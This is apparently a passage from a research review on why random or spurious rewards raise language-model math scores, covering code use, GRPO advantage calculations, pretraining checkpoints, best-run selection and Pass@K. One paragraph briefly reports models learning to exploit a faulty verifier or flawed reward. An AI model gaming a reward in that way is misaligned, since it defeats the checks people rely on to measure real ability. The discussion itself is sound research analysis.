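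Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained code. It got 60.9% of these right, compared with 28.0% of its answers in prose. Most of the wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it later fell as the model became more accurate in prose.

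Shao and colleagues suspect that the model saw many solutions that used code during pretraining. It still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against simple recall of answers. But when they retold a problem with a different story, it stopped writing code, so its use of code seems to depend on familiar wording.

### How much of the gain comes from switching to code

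If $f$ is the share of answers with code, overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=f\,a_{\text{code}}+(1-f)\,a_{\text{prose}}$$

At the original accuracies of 60.9% with code and 28.0% without, raising $f$ from 65% to 95.6% adds about 10 points, roughly half of the 21.4 points the model gained under random rewards. Even if it had used code for every question, it would have scored 60.9%, less than the 70.8% it reached. More frequent code can therefore explain the whole gain only if the model switched to code on questions especially well suited to it, or if its code improved.

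Shao and colleagues also compared the model's answers to the same 500 questions before and after 150 steps of training. The table shows the results for random rewards. Some of the published group sizes are inconsistent, so the table's counts are calculated from the totals and accuracies.

| Before training | After training | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
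| Code | Prose | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Prose | Code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Prose | Prose | 33 | 15 | 31 |
| All | All | 500 | 247 | 325 |

For any group of questions $d$, they define its contribution to the gain as

$$C_d=\frac{\text{net increase in correct answers within }d}{\text{net increase in correct answers overall}}$$

Questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers, or 82%. Averaged over the different rewards, such questions accounted for 58.3% of the gain for this model and 78.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On questions where the model used code both before and after random-reward training, it did slightly worse after training.

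This does not prove that switching to code caused the improvement. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the questions that switched, but it also rose by 48 points on the 33 questions that stayed in prose. That group is small, but its gain suggests that many of the original prose answers failed for some other reason, perhaps because they repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another behaviour that training easily brings out and that often accompanies higher accuracy.

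### Rewarding code and forbidding it

To test whether code raises scores, Shao and colleagues made each model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python." The last two columns show overall accuracy on MATH-500 without and with this sentence.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose | Usual score | Score with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
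| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The opening helped both Qwen2.5-Math models, as expected, and hurt most of the others. But it must do more than change how often a model writes code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers, with 39.9% accuracy, yet the opening lowered its score to 22.2%. The opening also raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had never written code on its own, by 10 points.

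Another experiment trained models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as from the Python opening, while the other models improved little.

The opposite test added a ban on code to several rewards, so a response had to meet the original condition and also avoid the word "python". With this ban, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, but its gains shrank on the AMC and AIME. Correct rewards still helped. Code therefore seems necessary for the gain from the format reward but not for most of the gain from incorrect labels.

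The same test does not work with random rewards. If answers containing code always get a reward of 0, the reward is no longer random, and it trains the model to write prose.

### When the habit is a bad one

Writing code more often hurts a model's performance if its code is poor. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in nearly every answer but were more accurate when they answered in prose. The prose figures come from few answers, about 39 for Qwen and 10 for OLMo.

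Informative rewards can correct a bad habit such as Qwen2.5-7B's use of code. The rewards that changed how this model approached problems produced an average gain of 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that gain came from questions on which the model switched from code to prose. *Mirage or Method?* also found that correct rewards reduced the model's use of code, while format and random rewards had no significant effect on it. If training with random rewards mainly strengthens a model's usual behaviour, it will preserve bad habits as well as good ones, which may be why random rewards did not clearly help Qwen2.5-7B.

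The results of banning code support this explanation. Format and incorrect-label rewards harmed OLMo2-7B-SFT when used alone, but raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points when combined with the ban.

Behaviours other than code reasoning can also matter. *Mirage or Method?* found almost no code in a Llama model's responses, before or after training, on the two kinds of logic puzzle where spurious rewards helped it, so something else must have improved the model's answers.

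A model's existing abilities also affect how much harm a flawed reward causes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could not exploit a faulty verifier because it was too weak to produce the response the verifier would wrongly accept. In another experiment they cite, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a flawed reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, whereas Qwen models of similar size did.

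### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards are more likely to help models that are already strong on the training problems. Their main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training collapsed, and it also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar gain. When they switched to harder problems from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly improved, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B made steady early gains.

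The evidence from the weaker model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is disputed. Shao and colleagues found that it did improve under random rewards, though only after 100 steps. The two models also differ in more than strength, since R1-Distill-Llama-8B is larger, belongs to another family and had already trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues support their claim with a calculation. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct reward gives these responses a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. A random reward usually gives them less, and the shortfall is what Chen and colleagues call damage, $\Delta$. Its average is

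$$\mathbb E[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the average damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the damage is smaller for stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

That conclusion does not follow, because the average damage equals the advantage that a correct reward would have given. Subtracting the damage from that advantage leaves zero for every value of $n_c$. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain from a correct reward.

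The formula is also symmetric, so a group with two correct responses out of 16 has the same average damage as one with 14. If low damage led to improvement, very weak models should benefit as much as very strong ones.

Chen and colleagues also separate two kinds of error. Let $f$ be the number of incorrect responses that receive a reward and $g$ the number of correct responses that do not. They prove that, when most responses are correct, groups with $f>g$ cause less of the total damage than groups with $g>f$. But rearranging their definition gives

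$$\Delta=\frac{n_c f+(G-n_c)\,g}{G}$$

On average, $f$ is $(G-n_c)/2$ and $g$ is $n_c/2$, so each kind of error causes half the damage, however strong the model is. A stronger model gives fewer incorrect answers that could be rewarded by chance, but each one that is rewarded does more damage.

The same calculation accounts for the steadier scores of accurate models, as noted earlier, but it does not explain why a score would rise.

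The shared-response experiment by Mao and colleagues is a more direct test. Both checkpoints had the same number of incorrect responses rewarded by chance, yet one gained 2.9 points on average, while the other, which had started at only 13.5%, gained 13.7. This shows that the number of correct responses is not enough to predict the result. The researchers note that the finding does not contradict Chen and colleagues' calculation, which concerns models training on their own responses.

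### Following one model through pretraining

To find out when a model becomes able to benefit, Mao and colleagues trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic word problems. 25 checkpoints came from general pretraining and 12 from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. They trained each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. Each run lasted 500 updates, and each update used four responses to one problem. They then tested the model on 200 new problems.

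One paper describes three stages of model training. An early checkpoint is dormant and learns little from either correct or random rewards. A later one is receptive and learns from correct rewards but hardly from random ones. During mid-training, the model becomes what the paper calls autodidactic, or self-taught, and can improve even under random rewards.

| Checkpoint | Stage | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
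|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | Dormant | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | Receptive | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Autodidactic | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

They use the term reachability for how far a model can improve under a given training budget and set of allowed methods. For a starting model $\theta_0$ and budget $B$, they define it as

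$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\;\mathbb E_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

where $\mathfrak A$ is the set of allowed training methods, $U$ is the randomness in a run and $J$ is the score after training. It is the highest average score that any allowed method can achieve. If random-reward training is one of those methods, its average gain is a lower bound on the possible improvement.

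The starting score can be a poor guide to how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints of the model, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion training tokens, both scored 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one, and the averages over four runs were 5.3% and 31.1%. The later checkpoint had evidently learned something useful that its score did not yet reflect.

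Training with random rewards did not reveal this difference. The average score afterward was 3.0% from both checkpoints, and the later checkpoint's best run was slightly worse than the earlier one's. This pair therefore shows that training with correct rewards can uncover hidden ability, but not that training with random rewards can.

Mid-training also added data similar to the test, including questions from the GSM8K training set and other arithmetic problems of the same kind. The test problems were newly generated, so recalling specific answers is unlikely to explain the gains. But the model had practised this type of problem shortly before random rewards began to work, and that practice may matter more than its overall level of development.

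The timing differed between tasks and models. Correct rewards already brought the 462-billion-token checkpoint to 97.5% on looking up invented facts given in the prompt, although it still learned little arithmetic. On arithmetic, random rewards raised a late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%. SmolLM2-1.7B reached as much as 78% with correct rewards, but never more than 8.5% with random ones.

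Mao and colleagues found a similar order in supervised training, where training on complete worked solutions became effective earlier than training on solutions with the numbers hidden. This suggests that the stages are not specific to GRPO, though the comparison is rough because results for individual supervised runs were unavailable.

### The best run and the average run

Much of the evidence for the third stage comes from the best of eight runs. At all 12 mid-training checkpoints, at least one random-reward run finished above the starting score on arithmetic. But the average gain at each checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and was negative at four of them. Of the 96 runs, 15 finished with at least 50% accuracy and 55 finished below their starting accuracy. The average gain across all 96 was only 3.7 points.

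The best run and the average differ more on the lookup task. With random rewards, the best of eight runs from the first mid-training checkpoint tested rose from 55.0% to 81.0%, but the eight runs averaged 18.2%. The average score fell at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, by 7 to 37 points, although the best run improved at three of them.

Random changes can affect an average in this way even if they favour no answer. Mao and colleagues show that when the average update $\hat g$ is zero, the expected change in a smooth measure of performance $f$ is approximately

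$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $C$ measures the spread of the updates, and $\nabla^2 f$ is the curvature of performance as a function of the weights. $C$ and $\nabla^2 f$ both depend on the starting model. The formula shows why the effects of equal and opposite updates need not cancel.

Suppose a model behaves usefully 10% of the time, and training is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of that behavior by 1. The probability becomes 23.2% or 3.9%, so the average rises to 13.6%. Starting from 90%, the same shifts lower the average to 86.4%. This asymmetry may help explain why weak arithmetic checkpoints could gain on average while checkpoints that were already good at the lookup task lost. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some weak checkpoints also lost.

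The high arithmetic scores also depend on lenient marking. The main marking program accepted an answer in several forms and, if it found none, took the last number in the response. A stricter program required the answer on a separate line in the requested format. All 15 runs that scored at least 50% under lenient marking scored below 50% under strict marking, and 11 scored zero. Training made the correct number easier to extract, but the models still did not follow the instructions.

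Some starting scores were also too low, because an untrained model sometimes answered the question and then wrote and answered another, so the program could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first answer, the OLMo-3 checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 53% instead of 15.5%. They could not apply this check to all the trained models because they lacked the complete responses. They acknowledge that random-reward training may teach a model something superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

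### Choosing the best run uses the correct answers

Mao and colleagues prove that random-reward training itself uses no information about correctness. If a run were repeated with the same random choices but a different answer key, the model would change in exactly the same way, because neither the rewards nor the updates depend on the key.

Picking the best run by its accuracy uses the answer key. Selecting one of $N$ runs can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, or 3 bits for eight runs and 5 bits for 32. Even these few bits can change the score a lot, because one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. The researchers also chose their training settings after an exploratory search of 1,224 runs, so correct answers had influenced the experiment before the main runs began.

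A best run shows that training can bring the model to that score from its starting point, but without correct answers, nobody could tell which run to keep. The paper's definition of reachability uses the average over runs, which a best run can greatly exceed. Anyone who had the correct answers would do better to use them for training. With correct rewards, 44 of the 48 runs from mid-training checkpoints finished above 95%.

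### Training on meaningless questions

The random-token runs described earlier were part of a larger comparison in which Mao and colleagues varied the training questions but kept the rewards random. They always tested the last mid-training checkpoint on ordinary arithmetic problems, where its starting score was 20.5%. All but the last kind of training text came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

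| Training text | Runs | Best final accuracy | Average final accuracy | Runs ending at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 15 |
| The same questions with their words shuffled | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 6 |
| Unrelated questions from other subjects | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 1 |
| Random tokens | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 8 |
| Random tokens without the instruction | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 |

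The best runs suggest that a model can improve even when the training questions are nonsense, as long as it is told to do mathematics. But when the questions were random tokens, adding that instruction lowered the average score from 20.4% to 17.5%. With the instruction, training changed the model's mathematical performance much more, usually for the worse.

Mao and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the instruction brings out abilities that training can act on. A simpler explanation is that the test prompts contain the same instruction, so changes learned with it carry over to the test. In the runs without the instruction, the weights moved slightly further on average, so too little change was not the reason those runs failed. Training probably changed how the model in those runs responds to random text, with little effect on its arithmetic.

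Training with random rewards can also fail when the questions are real but too different from the test. In an experiment that Mao and colleagues cite, random rewards improved a Qwen2.5-Math model when it trained on mathematics problems, but when it trained on general chat prompts, it improved little on MATH and got worse on the AMC.

### What correct rewards add

Correct rewards can favour a good method over a bad one even if the good method is rare at first, but random rewards cannot. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, for instance, correct rewards raised arithmetic accuracy by 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

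Researchers disagree about whether correct rewards teach new abilities or only make existing ones easier to bring out, a view often called elicitation. Shao and colleagues support the elicitation view for spurious rewards, explaining in their ICML summary that strengthening a useful habit can raise benchmark scores without teaching new reasoning skills.

For correct rewards, the main evidence for elicitation comes from letting models try each problem many times. Pass@$K$ is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $K$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success is

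$$1-(1-p)^K$$

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $K$, grew. They concluded that the starting model can already produce every correct line of reasoning the trained model produces, and that training only makes those lines more likely while reducing the range of problems the model can solve.

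Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that many attempts make it easy to guess the correct answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and used another language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME 2024 and 2025, even when both had 1,024 attempts per problem. The lead was especially clear on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC problems, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

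The checker is the weak point of this evidence, because it may make mistakes or prefer the style of trained models. Wen and colleagues checked each response several times and inspected some of the disputed cases by hand. Their results on programming problems do not need such a checker, because running a program against tests makes lucky guesses much less likely. On most versions of the programming benchmark, AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than its starting model, even with many attempts. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so correct rewards can help even after that kind of training.

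Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. Sound reasoning then receives an average reward of 0.9 and flawed reasoning 0.2, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Under a coin-flip reward, both receive an average of 0.5. The explanation still depends on pretraining, because the model must already produce some sound reasoning, and this reasoning must lead to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

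The amount of training may matter too. The Interconnects post of May 2025 argues that small academic experiments mostly bring out existing behaviour, while much larger-scale training could teach new behaviour. It cites programs that learned to play Go and chess better than any human as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge. The post's author could only guess at the time how much computing power the leading companies devoted to this kind of training.

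These results do not settle whether correct rewards mainly teach new abilities or elicit existing ones, and the answer may differ between tasks. For random rewards, Mao and colleagues suggest measuring Pass@$K$ before and after training. If training with random rewards only makes existing solutions more likely, the untrained model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts, $K$, grows.
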